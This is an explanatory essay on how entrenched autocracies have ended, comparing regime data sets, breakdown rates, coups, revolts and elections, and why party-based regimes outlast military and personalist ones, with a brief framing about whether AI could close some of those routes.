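# How entrenched autocracies have ended, and which of those endings AI could prevent

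## What counts as the end of an autocracy?

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a country whose rulers gained or keep power by means other than reasonably free and fair competitive elections. Military juntas, communist parties, royal families and individual strongmen have all run autocracies. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counted 54 of them in power in 2010 and put the share of the world's countries under autocratic government at about a third. Many others had ended before then. Some were overthrown by their own officers, protesters in the capital, rebels or foreign armies. Others ended when the ruling party lost an election or reformers in government changed the rules.

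Autocrats have so far needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI could do their work, some of the ways autocracies have ended in the past might no longer be possible. Judging whether AI could have this effect requires a reliable record of past endings, but researchers do not fully agree on when an autocracy has ended.

### Rulers, regimes and spells

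A dictator can lose power while the dictatorship carries on. When Islamist militants assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and governed with the same group under the same rules. President Zine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled mass protests in January 2011, and members of his elite then cooperated in a move to democracy. Mass protests also drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, but clerics replaced his monarchy with their own autocracy.

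We can distinguish these cases using three units of measurement. The smallest is one ruler's time in office. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that decide who can rule and who influences policy, so one regime can have several successive rulers. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of years without democracy, and it can contain several regimes. In Egypt in 1981, only the ruler changed. Iran had a regime breakdown (the end of a regime, whatever follows it) in 1979, but its autocratic spell continued. Of the three countries, only Tunisia saw its autocratic spell end.

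Autocracy often survives the fall of a leader or a regime. Geddes and colleagues found that since the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Informal rules are hard to observe, especially where a dictator keeps a parliament and a constitution for show, so researchers look at people instead. A dictator's ruling coalition consists of everyone whose support he needs to stay in power, such as generals, party bosses, relatives and the head of the secret police. Geddes and colleagues focus on a smaller "leadership group", the few people who actually make the most important decisions. An earlier theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors classified governments by the size of the group that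 keeps the leader in office, relative to the wider pool from which that group comes. Geddes, Wright and Frantz think size leaves out too much, because two equally small and equally repressive juntas can serve different interests if they draw their officers from different ethnic groups. Where ethnicity is central to a country's politics, they count a coup that replaces one such junta with the other as the end of a regime. If a general ousts another from the same inner circle, they record only a new leader.

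### Dating a regime

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in independent countries with more than one million inhabitants. They count a regime as beginning when a leader takes power without winning a qualifying election or constitutionally succeeding an elected leader. A qualifying election is either a direct, reasonably fair and competitive one in which at least 10 percent of the population could vote, or an indirect one by a body that voters had mostly chosen in that way. A regime also begins when an elected government later becomes autocratic, for example by arresting opposition politicians, or when the army permits elections but bars a popular party or dictates important policies.

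There are likewise three ways for a regime to end. Someone other than the incumbent or an ally can win a competitive election and take office. Force can remove the government, with one that follows different rules replacing it. Or the ruling group can itself change the rules so far that a different set of people can lead or make policy. For each ending, the data give the date, the scale of the killing and how the regime ended, such as through a lost election, a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency, an invasion or a rule change by insiders. The coders supplied facts, such as how many people died, and the three authors made the harder judgments about what an event meant.

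A second project, the Historical Regime Data, covers a far longer period. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents the data, which cover more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 polities from 1789 to 2016. The polities include colonies and former states such as Bavaria. The project's definition of a regime follows Geddes closely, but it counts smaller rule changes as the start of a new regime. For example, a new regime begins when a country where contested elections already decide who governs extends the vote from men to all adults. A transitional government that lasts a few weeks also counts as a regime. Coders chose the main process behind each breakdown from 14 categories, one of which is for regimes that still exist, and could mark several processes where, say, a revolt led to a coup. In the country-years that both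 projects cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 487 (280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods).

Iran illustrates where the extra regimes come from. Geddes and colleagues count one monarchy from 1925, when Reza Shah Pahlavi founded his dynasty, to the revolution of 1979. They treat his son's succession only as a change of ruler. Over the same period, Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of August 1953, which removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, with help from the CIA (how much help is disputed). They also give a separate entry to the weeks between the Shah's flight on 16 January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic on 1 April, when a Regency Council tried to rule in his absence.

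The disagreement over 1953 is about how much power Mossadegh had. Djuve and colleagues treat the years before the coup as a different system from the personal monarchy after it, because an elected prime minister governed in more than name. Geddes and colleagues concede that the Mossadegh period might have led to democracy in other circumstances, but note that it did not and argue that the Shah kept the ability to choose governments and to open or close the political system at will. Both readings are defensible, though the Shah needed a coup to remove Mossadegh, so for a while at least he could not choose governments very freely.

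The two data sets give different answers about how often foreign powers end autocracies and how often very old regimes fall. In the first, Iran has one ending before the Islamic Republic, a revolution against a regime more than fifty years old. In the second, it has four, including an invasion and a foreign-backed coup, and none of the regimes lasted much beyond 25 years.

### Records of leaders and of democracy

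Several other well-known data sets track leaders rather than regimes. Archigos, by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, records when political leaders entered and left office, and whether they were then exiled, imprisoned or killed. Milan Svolik's data, for 1946 to 2008, also date leaders' entries and exits, and flag those who faced term limits, so that researchers can exclude presidents who step down on schedule. Svolik records authoritarian spells too. His coding of Iran is the simplest of all, with a single spell in which the breaks that Djuve and colleagues identify are changes of leader. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer file on leaders since 1789, which deliberately defines a leader loosely, as someone at or near the top of political power in a territory.

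*Episodes of regime transformation* (2023), by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, tracks changes in how democratic a country is, rather than rulers or regimes. It uses an index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, that scores how democratic each country's elections are every year, from 0 to 1. An episode of democratization begins when the score rises by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total rise reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stays flat for five years, drops by 0.03 in a single year, or drops by 0.10 over five years. The same thresholds in reverse define episodes of decline. The paper lists 680 episodes in both directions between 1900 and 2019, and only 32 percent produced a transition between autocracy and democracy. Some of the rest could not have, because the country was already a democracy and became more democratic.

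This method also records near misses as episodes, such as when an autocracy loosened control and then tightened it again, or settled into holding flawed multiparty elections. A list of breakdowns would omit these cases, creating a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases a researcher observes already differed from the rest. Someone who studies only the openings that ended in democracy will overestimate how dangerous it is for an autocrat to open up. However, the method may record no episode when one dictatorship replaces another that was about as repressive, because the score hardly changes.

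The records of regimes are also getting old. The QoG Institute's *Autocratic Regime Data* lists June 2014 as the last update of the Geddes data, which stop in 2010, just before the Arab Spring brought down its first ruler. For a later book, *How Dictatorships Work*, the same authors added traits that vary over a regime's life, as Frantz notes in *Autocratic Regime Data Set*. The 2018 edition of the Historical Regime Data runs to 2016. Xavier Marquez's *Man pages for xmarquez/AuthoritarianismBook* lists Archigos as version 4.1. Only the episodes data are current. Our World in Data (2026) has an edition covering 1900 to 2025, and V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers version 16 of its scores, from March 2026.

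### Four types of regime

Geddes and colleagues also classify regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. A party controls them in a dominant-party regime, the officer corps in a military regime, the royal family in a monarchy, and one individual, military or civilian, in a personalist regime. They assign rarer forms to one of these four types. They count mixed regimes with a ruling party as dominant-party regimes, along with South Africa before 1994, where elections were competitive but most of the population could not vote. They count countries where the army holds the real power behind elected politicians as military regimes.

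Military and personalist rule are easy to confuse because many personal dictators are soldiers. Idi Amin took power in Uganda as a general in 1971, yet Geddes, Wright and Frantz code his regime as personalist because he shut most of the military out of decisions. In a rival data set, José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland call an autocracy military if its leader has ever been an officer, and they count more than twice as many years of military rule. Their criterion is easier to replicate, but it groups juntas whose members can restrain their chairman with strongmen whom nobody can restrain. Geddes and colleagues distinguish them by asking, for example, who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. Some cases are still hard to classify. Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 were both grouped with party regimes, although their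 presidents had taken over much of the decision-making.

### What the wrong unit does to the answer

The usual measure of durability is the annual failure rate, or hazard, which is the probability that a regime in place at the start of a year ends during it. Small differences in this rate compound over the years. At a constant 5 percent a year, a regime has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. At 2.5 percent, the chance of lasting thirty years is 47 percent. Real rates are not constant, but these figures show why it matters if a measured rate is wrong by a factor of two.

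Errors of that size are what Geddes and colleagues found when they compared their regimes with the stand-ins that other researchers had used. In Archigos, the average time until an autocratic leader's ouster is about seven years, half the average life of a regime. Leader exits therefore understate how durable regimes are by about 50 percent. Democratization errs in the other direction. Polity, a long-running score of how democratic a country is, runs from −10 to 10, and a common practice is to treat an autocracy as over when it reaches 7. The median spell on that measure is 28 years, against a median of 14 for regimes, an overstatement of 100 percent. The classification by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland gives a median spell of 23 years. (Polity itself is now in difficulty: the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces it, lost its US government funding in February 2020 and has withheld or delayed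 updates since.)

The error varies with the type of regime, so a single correction won't fix it. In personalist dictatorships the ruler and the regime tend to fall together, so leader exits are a tolerable guide, but in monarchies rulers fall about twice as often as regimes do. Spells roughly match the lifetimes of party regimes and monarchies. The median military or personalist regime, however, lasts only eight years, and a typical spell in those countries contains several regimes in succession. Spell data therefore disproportionately miss the breakdowns of military and personalist dictatorships in poorer countries.

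The definition used can reverse a finding. In *Democracy and Development*, Adam Przeworski and co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the data behind this conclusion, which tracked continuous spells of dictatorship, could show only that crises do not bring democracy, and would have missed a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another. Polity scores give even odder results. They barely register Amin's overthrow of the civilian president Milton Obote, because both men ruled with few constraints. A variant of Polity that marks any three-point jump would record Iran's 1979 revolution as democratization.

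The figures of 50 and 100 percent assume that the Geddes coding gives the true length of a regime. Djuve and colleagues use a lower threshold and count nearly twice as many regimes in the same years. This makes the average regime shorter, so leader exits look less misleading and spells look more misleading. The direction of both errors seems reliable, but their exact size depends on judgments like the one about how to code Iran in 1953.

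### Which regimes were entrenched

A regime is entrenched if it has lasted for decades or survived at least one change of ruler. Iran's monarchy meets both tests under the Geddes coding. Amin's regime in Uganda meets neither, because it lasted only eight years and had one ruler.

Most regimes in the data were not entrenched by the test of years, since the median regime lasted 14 years, short of two decades. Half of the military and personalist regimes lasted eight years or less. The 54 regimes still in power in 2010 have since grown older or fallen, so updating the data would lengthen some lifetimes but not change the picture much. It is harder to tell how many regimes survived a change of ruler, because Geddes and colleagues publish no count. They do report that dictatorships persist after the fall of the dictator about half the time. But a regime that changed rulers regularly, like the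 one run by Mexico's dominant party, contributes many of those survivals by itself, so the share of regimes that outlived even one ruler could well be lower.

A simple count of endings therefore mostly shows how young regimes ended. Annual failure rates are somewhat better, because they count a fifty-year regime fifty times, once for each year. Even so, the way a six-year-old junta fell may be a poor guide to what would end a ruling party that has already survived several decades and a succession.

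## How often do autocracies end, and in what ways?

Between 1946 and 2010, about one autocratic regime in twenty ended each year. Geddes and colleagues observed their 280 regimes for a combined 4,587 years. *all_gwf_periods*, Xavier Marquez's tabulation of their data, lists 57 regimes as still in power on the last day of 2010. The other 223 had ended, which works out at 4.9 percent a year. They ended in the following ways:

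| How the regime ended | Regimes | Share of endings | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Election won by an opponent | 59 | 26% | 1.3% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Rebels or civil war | 17 | 8% | 0.4% |
| All other ways | 32 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Total | 223 | 100% | 4.9% |

*gwf_all*, Marquez's description of the same data, defines the four categories combined in the "other ways" row: insiders change the regime's rules, a foreign power invades or imposes a government, a new autocratic leader changes the rules and stays in power, or the state disappears or loses control of most of its territory. The tabulation names only the most common categories, so each of these four accounts for at most 17 endings. Foreign invasion or imposition therefore ended no more than one regime in thirteen.

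Reform from above is probably more common than the table suggests. In 31 of the 59 electoral endings, no incumbent ran. That group would include a junta that decided to leave and then called an election without fielding a candidate, even though the decisive choice came before the vote.

Coups, uprisings and rebels ended 132 of the 223 regimes. Even so, most of the endings (125) caused no deaths, while more than a thousand people died in 28.

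### Why rulers and regimes fall differently

Insiders account for a much larger share in counts of fallen dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identified 316 dictators who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. People from the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Removal by insiders is still the most common by a wide margin if we exclude dictators who had been in office for less than a year.

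Svolik's figure differs from the table partly because he excludes dictators who died naturally or left through a constitutional procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. If we also take elections out of the Geddes data, the share of coups rises from 35 to 47 percent, still far below Svolik's 68 percent.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from coups that replaced the ruler but left the regime in place. Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Ben Ali removing his predecessor in Tunisia in 1987. Neither event appears as an ending in the Geddes data, where the Soviet regime runs from 1917 to 1991 and the Tunisian one from 1956 to beyond 2010. Insider removals outnumber uprisings by more than six to one in Svolik's count,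 while coups outnumber uprisings by only two to one among the Geddes endings.

The main threat to a dictator is his colleagues, but crowds and voters are a larger part of the threat to his regime than of the threat to him. Many of the 205 removals by insiders in Svolik's count of dictators left the regime in place, so the count doesn't support the conclusion that a regime's own coalition is what will end it. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026), a newsletter commentary, uses the count to argue for that conclusion.

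Counts of coups also vary widely. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis, cites 245 coup-related removals from 1950 to 2024 in Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's data set. It also cites Archigos, in which coups make up somewhat more than half of about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015. The later years in the first data set can't explain a gap that large.

### Waves since 1789

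In the longer record of Djuve and colleagues, coups have also been the most common way for regimes to end since 1789, if military coups are counted together with those by other insiders, such as palace coups in monarchies. Counted separately, military coups fall just behind the largest category, "other guided transformation". This category covers various changes that incumbents directed, including moves from monarchy to republic, mergers of monarchies, new rules of succession and transfers of colonies to self-rule. The natural death of a leader is the rarest category, and assassination is only slightly more common.

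The data include democracies and colonies, so we can't read these rankings as shares for autocracies. The data do show that the rate of breakdown has varied widely over time. About 20 percent of regimes broke down in 1848, when revolts spread across Europe. From 1880 to the First World War, between 1 and 5 percent broke down each year. The rate came close to 20 percent again in the years right after each world war, and breakdowns have been relatively rare since 1995.

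Each route has its own peaks:

- Coups peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, but they were also frequent in the 1840s and 1850s and again in the 1930s.
- Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and had climbed back almost to those levels in the decade before 2016.
- Wars between states ended the most regimes in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War.
- Liberalization under the incumbents' guidance peaked around the end of the Cold War, with earlier high points in the 1820s and 1860s.

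One reason to be careful with the 4.9 percent figure is that it averages over 65 years that include the largest wave of coups in the series and the collapse of European communism. Regimes also tend to fall at around the same time, because they are involved in the same wars, depend on the same patrons, and have opponents who see revolts succeed elsewhere. The risk to an autocrat is therefore much lower than average in a quiet decade and much higher in a year like 1848.

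### Fewer coups, more revolts

The most discussed recent change is a shift from coups to mass revolts. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data on leaders to 2012 and defined a revolt as an exit caused by mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots. Revolts rose from 4 percent of autocrats' exits to 12 percent after the Cold War, and reached one in four between 2010 and 2012. Coups fell from about half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10 percent in the last decade of the data.

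Some of this rise is arithmetic, because when one kind of exit becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share even if they happen no more often. If coups fell from 50 to 10 percent of exits and nothing else changed, the share of revolts would rise from 4 percent to about 7. The actual figure is 12 percent, so revolts probably did become more common, but less than three times as common. The figure for 2010 to 2012 also depends heavily on the Arab Spring, and Egypt, one of its best-known cases, is ambiguous because protesters forced the crisis but a council of generals took over when Mubarak left.

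Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, point to two reasons for the decline in coups: Western powers' priorities changed after the Cold War, and military regimes became rarer, falling from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10 percent since. They expected revolts to keep becoming more common, partly because social media makes it easier to organize protests and publicize abuses.

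Events since 2020 suggest that coups are not dying out. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020, in Guinea and Sudan in 2021, in Burkina Faso in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. Several of those coups removed elected governments, so they don't all show how autocracies end. Revolts have continued too. In 2024, protesters drove out Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's increasingly autocratic prime minister. We can't use these cases to work out how the share of each type of exit has changed, because that would require data on every autocrat's exit, including the quiet ones. But given the earlier waves, I would not treat the low coup rate of the 2000s as permanent.

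### What replaces a fallen regime

Most autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, but the odds of democracy depended heavily on how the old regime ended. Geddes and colleagues distinguish coerced endings (coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions) from those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of endings through elections or insider rule changes.

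Revolts lead to democracy more often than other coerced endings do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of revolts and 10 percent of successful coups. The two sets of findings are fairly consistent, although one covers rulers and the other regimes. If we apply the 45 and 10 percent rates to the 38 uprisings and 77 coups in the table, and assume that no rebel victory led to democracy, we get about 25 democracies from 132 endings, or 19 percent.

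This does not prove that a peaceful exit causes democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz note that they did not control for other differences between the countries, and the conditions that let a regime negotiate its exit may also help democracy survive afterwards. Timing also matters, because breakdowns have led to democracy more often since the Cold War.

Rulers also tend to fare better when democracy replaces their regime. Of the leaders in office when their regime collapsed, 60 percent escaped death, prison and exile if democracy followed, compared with 27 percent if another autocracy followed.

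### Do regimes get safer with age?

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 5 percent a year, about 8 percent of regimes last 50 years and 0.6 percent last a century. At 2.5 percent, 28 percent last 50 years and 8 percent last a century. Halving the rate more than triples the number of regimes that last 50 years and multiplies the number that last a century by about thirteen, so preventing even one common type of ending could greatly increase the number of long-lived regimes.

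But the failure rate seems to be lower for regimes more than 30 years old, based on a rough check of the start and end dates in *all_gwf_periods*. Of the 280 autocratic regimes, 57 lasted more than 30 years (coincidentally, the same number were still in power in 2010), and 30 of these had ended by the end of 2010. Counting only the years since 1946, the 57 regimes spent a total of about 1,000 years in power after passing the age of 30, so they failed at about 3 percent a year. Regimes aged 30 or less failed at about 5.4 percent a year.

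One explanation is entrenchment. Over time, a regime may build a loyal police force, settle how it handles succession and weaken its opponents. The other is a selection effect, in which weak regimes fall early and the strong ones remain.

Selection alone can produce a drop of this size. If half of all new regimes are fragile and fail at a constant 10 percent a year, and the other half are sturdy and fail at a constant 2 percent, the group's failure rate starts at 6 percent. After 30 years, 4 percent of the fragile regimes and 55 percent of the sturdy ones are left. The survivors are almost all sturdy, so the group's failure rate has dropped to 2.6 percent, although no regime has become safer.

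Real regimes differ by about this much. In the Geddes data, military regimes fail at about 13 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent, so the oldest regimes were bound to include few juntas. To find out how much entrenchment adds, we would have to compare regimes that started equally strong, and nobody can measure initial strength directly. Djuve and colleagues include a regime's age in their statistical models, but only to adjust for it while they study income, growth and democracy.

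The explanation makes little difference when predicting how long an old regime will last, because an old regime's risk of ending is low either way. It matters for young regimes. If entrenchment explains the drop in risk, any regime that survives its first decades becomes safer. If selection explains it, a fragile regime that outside help keeps alive for 30 years will still be fragile when the help stops.

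### How the oldest regimes ended

The case list gives dates without causes, but the histories of the 30 regimes that ended after more than 30 years in power are well known. Coups ended six, in Yemen (1962), Afghanistan (1973), Ethiopia and Portugal (1974), Liberia (1980) and Ivory Coast (1999). Rebels won in Nicaragua in 1979 and in Zaire in 1997. Mass protest was the main cause in Iran, Romania and Czechoslovakia. Eight more regimes ended when opposition parties or candidates won elections, in Poland, Hungary, Mongolia, South Africa, Mexico, Taiwan, Senegal and Kenya. In Spain, insiders dismantled Franco's regime after his death.

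The other ten are harder to assign to a single route. In Indonesia, for example, protests and a financial crisis forced Suharto out in 1998, his successor opened up the political system, and the ruling party lost the election of 1999. Depending on how we classify such cases, coups ended between a fifth and a third of these old regimes, compared with 35 percent of all regimes. Old regimes may be somewhat better protected against coups, but there are too few cases to be sure.

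These 30 endings were not independent either, since ten were the collapses of communist regimes between 1989 and 1993. Without those ten, the failure rate for regimes more than 30 years old drops from about 3 percent to about 2.5 percent.

Events since 2010 look similar. Of the 27 old regimes still standing then, about eight had fallen by the end of 2024. Four fell in the Arab Spring: Tunisia's, Egypt's, Libya's and Yemen's. Ruling parties that had governed since independence lost elections in Malaysia in 2018 and Botswana in 2024. Officers removed Gabon's president in 2023, and rebels drove out Bashar al-Assad in Syria in 2024. Counting Egypt and Gabon is debatable, since people from the old regime took over in both. With or without them, the rate is roughly 2 to 2.5 percent a year.

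Hungary may be another example, though of a younger autocracy. Armitage recounts that the European Parliament called the country an "electoral autocracy" in 2022, and that voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power in April 2026, giving the opposition Tisza party 138 of 199 seats. The election ended an autocracy only if Orbán had limited competition enough for Hungary to count as one.

V-Dem's yearly reports on which countries are becoming more or less democratic cover much more than endings of this kind. In March 2026, for example, V-Dem moved the United States from its category of liberal democracies to that of electoral democracies, a move away from democracy on its scale, but no autocracy began or ended. The totals of countries moving in each direction therefore don't measure how often autocracies fail.

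## Why do party-based autocracies outlast personalist and military ones?

How long an autocracy lasts depends heavily on who controls it. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, about 13 percent of military regimes and 2 percent of monarchies fail each year. At those rates, a military regime has a 25 percent chance of lasting ten years, and a monarchy has an 82 percent chance. Party regimes are much closer to monarchies, and probably only a few percent of them fail each year. Their leaders lose office slightly more often than monarchs, who fall at about 5 percent a year, but the gap between the leader's risk and the regime's risk is even wider than in monarchies.

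An older version of the data allows a clearer comparison with personalist regimes. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, sorted 163 regimes into personalist, military, single-party and mixed types. "Single-party" was her earlier name for dominant-party regimes and included countries where other parties legally competed. The annual rates and ten-year chances below are converted from her five-year rates.

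| Type | Failed in an average five-year period | Annual rate | Chance of lasting ten years | Average life of regimes that had ended | Still in power in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-party | 8% | 1.7% | 85% | 23 years | 50% |
| Personalist | 20% | 4.4% | 64% | 15 years | 16% |
| Military | 35% | 8.3% | 42% | 9 years | 11% |

The military rate is lower here than in the newer data partly because Geddes left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. She also excluded monarchies and party regimes that a foreign army kept in power, such as East Germany's. Even without those Soviet dependents, the share of party regimes that ended rose from 4 percent between 1985 and 1989 to 26 percent in the next five years.

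### What each faction stands to lose

Every ruling group contains factions that compete for posts and disagree about policy. Geddes uses simple game-theory models to argue that these quarrels are more dangerous to some regimes than to others, because officers, party officials and a dictator's cronies stand to lose different amounts when the regime ends.

In her account, professional officers care more about the army's survival, unity and budget than about governing. They most fear a civil war in which one part of the army fights another. In the game below, most officers would rather stay in barracks and a minority would rather rule. Each cell gives the majority's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

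| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority intervenes | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority stays in barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

The −20 represents the dismissal, prison or execution that a minority faces if it attempts a coup alone. The majority suffers too, because the government watches the whole army more closely afterwards. Both factions do better by acting together, whether they govern or stay in the barracks, and neither can gain by acting alone.

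So one faction can bring the rest of the army along if it moves first and the others believe it will succeed. Plotters in Spain relied on this in 1981, when they seized parliament and expected other officers to accept the result. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to say he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, and others because they concluded that most of the army would now oppose the coup. Geddes quotes one plotter as saying that next time they should cut the King's phone line.

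The same logic can lead an army to give up power. If a military president announces a return to barracks, officers who would have preferred to stay in power lose little by following him, since most keep their ranks and salaries, while resisting could split the army. A serious quarrel within a junta is therefore often enough to end military rule.

Party officials have no barracks to return to. In their game, the leader's faction is listed first:

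| | Rival faction in office | Rival faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's faction in office | 10, 8 | 9, 3 |
| Leader's faction out of office | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Geddes compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the stag only if all cooperate. But cooperation is more stable under her payoffs, because each faction does best by holding office whatever the other does, while a hunter in a stag hunt should give up if the others do. The payoffs also suggest why ruling parties tend to share posts with rivals. A faction that the leader has shut out gets 3, but it would get 5 by holding seats in opposition after the party lost power. A faction stays loyal as long as the party gives it a share of posts or nobody expects the party to lose power.

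In a personalist regime, the leader decides how much to share, and his rivals then decide whether to plot against him. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) models plotting as a gamble that succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful plot is worth 10 to the rivals, a failed one is worth −20, and the leader's payments for their support are worth 2. Plotting is worthwhile only if 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, which requires *p* to be above 73 percent. If the leader runs out of money and pays them nothing, the threshold drops only to 67 percent.

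A leader who can detect most plots can therefore keep nearly everything for his own faction. Better surveillance, including AI surveillance, would lower *p* and let him share even less, but it would help his followers much less once he was gone. Plots become far more attractive when the leader is seriously ill or loses control of the security forces. Only four of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's 1999 data survived for long after their leader's death or removal. Personalist regimes also reward a narrower group than parties do, often one clan or region, which leaves more outsiders with a reason to rebel.

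### Do the games fit the record?

Geddes found that the differences in lifespan remained after adjusting for income, economic growth, region and foreign imposition. Income or region might otherwise have explained them, since military regimes are common in Latin America and personalist ones in Africa. Across 2,118 country-years, military regimes were 3.6 times as likely to break down as personalist regimes, and single-party regimes were only a third as likely. Also adjusting for civil war and the Muslim share of the population barely changed either figure.

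How regimes end is better evidence for the games, because it bears on what insiders want. Geddes and colleagues found that force contributed to more than 80 percent of personalist breakdowns and more than 60 percent of dominant-party ones. Military regimes more often ended through elections or rule changes by insiders, as we would expect if many officers were willing to leave power.

What happens to leaders after they lose office helps explain the difference. Among personalist dictators, 69 percent faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of party leaders. Even when a democracy replaced the regime, only 36 percent of personalist leaders escaped punishment, compared with 80 percent of party leaders and 63 percent of military leaders. Personalist dictators therefore have good reason to distrust a negotiated exit.

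It also takes less economic pressure to bring down a military regime than a single-party one. According to Geddes, income per person had grown by an average of 0.4 percent in the year before military regimes fell, but had shrunk by about 4 percent before single-party regimes fell.

This evidence doesn't prove that officers leave because they fear a divided army. Juntas often take power during a crisis, promise to restore order and then lose their justification for staying, which would make them short-lived even if their officers never quarrelled. Adjusting for income and region doesn't rule out this explanation.

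The classification also exaggerates the differences in how long regimes last. When a regime changed type over time, Geddes classified all of it by its later and usually more stable period. Juntas often try to stop one officer from taking over. Chile's chose Augusto Pinochet partly because he seemed dutiful and uncharismatic, but he took over anyway. If an officer sidelines his colleagues completely and rules for another twenty years, the whole period counts as personalist. Juntas that collapse before anyone can do this stay in the military category and lower its average duration.

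The coding of party regimes has a similar problem. A regime could qualify as single-party if its party had never lost control of the executive since coming to power and usually won more than two thirds of the seats. If the party held and won elections that observers judged free and fair, the regime still counted as a surviving autocracy. Under a less demanding test for democratization, the share of single-party regimes still in power in 1998 drops from 50 to 33 percent. That is still well above the share for the other types, so the coding explains only part of the gap.

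### Promises of future office

The benefits of loyalty are a given in the games, but supporters also have to believe that a dictator will keep providing them. He can promise a general or governor a share of power today and arrest him next year. Svolik's model of power-sharing starts from this problem.

Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a ruling party makes a dictator's promises to share power more believable. If the party controls who gets which post, ambitious politicians have a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting. Regular multiparty elections can also strengthen the party against the dictator, since insiders who feel cheated can threaten to leave and run against him. Mexico's ruling party replaced the president every six years, so a politician who missed out could hope to do better under the next one.

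Jason Brownlee made a related argument in a 2007 book comparing four countries. In Egypt and Malaysia, ruling parties gave quarrelling elites a place to settle disputes and a long-term reason to stay. Iran and the Philippines lacked such parties, and insiders who lost an argument were more likely to join the opposition. Mubarak lost power in Egypt in 2011, and Malaysia's ruling party lost power in 2018. Both regimes had lasted for decades, so this doesn't refute Brownlee's argument, but a party that can manage elite disputes may still lose to crowds or voters.

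### Does the party come first?

Several scholars think a dictator can't easily gain these benefits and last longer just by founding a party, because durable parties get their strength from conflict around the time they took power.

Benjamin Smith argues that parties which began with strong opponents and little money had to build local organizations and make real concessions to allies. Parties that began with weak opponents and plenty of oil money or aid could buy support instead, which left them with weaker organizations and alliances when the money ran out. Dan Slater argues that urban and communal unrest in Malaysia and Singapore frightened elites into accepting higher taxes and a stronger state and party, which they kept supporting long afterwards.

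Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way make a similar argument about revolutions. A long armed struggle binds the leaders together, and the rebel army becomes the new state's army, with commanders who belong to the party. Revolutionaries also tend to destroy the landowners, churches and old officer corps that opponents could organize around. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and by 2020 the regimes in China and Cuba had each lasted more than 60.

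But these examples include only revolutionary regimes that lasted. The Khmer Rouge also won a civil war and destroyed almost every rival institution in Cambodia, but a Vietnamese invasion removed them after less than four years. Many other revolutionary movements never took power. A movement that can win a civil war was probably cohesive before the war ended, so we can't attribute all of its later strength to the war.

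The harder problem for the theory is that most ruling parties are weak. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2008 and found that most of their ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of the founding leader, including many that earlier researchers had treated as the basis of single-party regimes. Guinea's ruling party had branches throughout the country under Sékou Touré, but soldiers seized power within days of his death in 1984 and dissolved it. Tanzania's ruling party, by contrast, stayed in power after its founder, Julius Nyerere, gave up the presidency in 1985.

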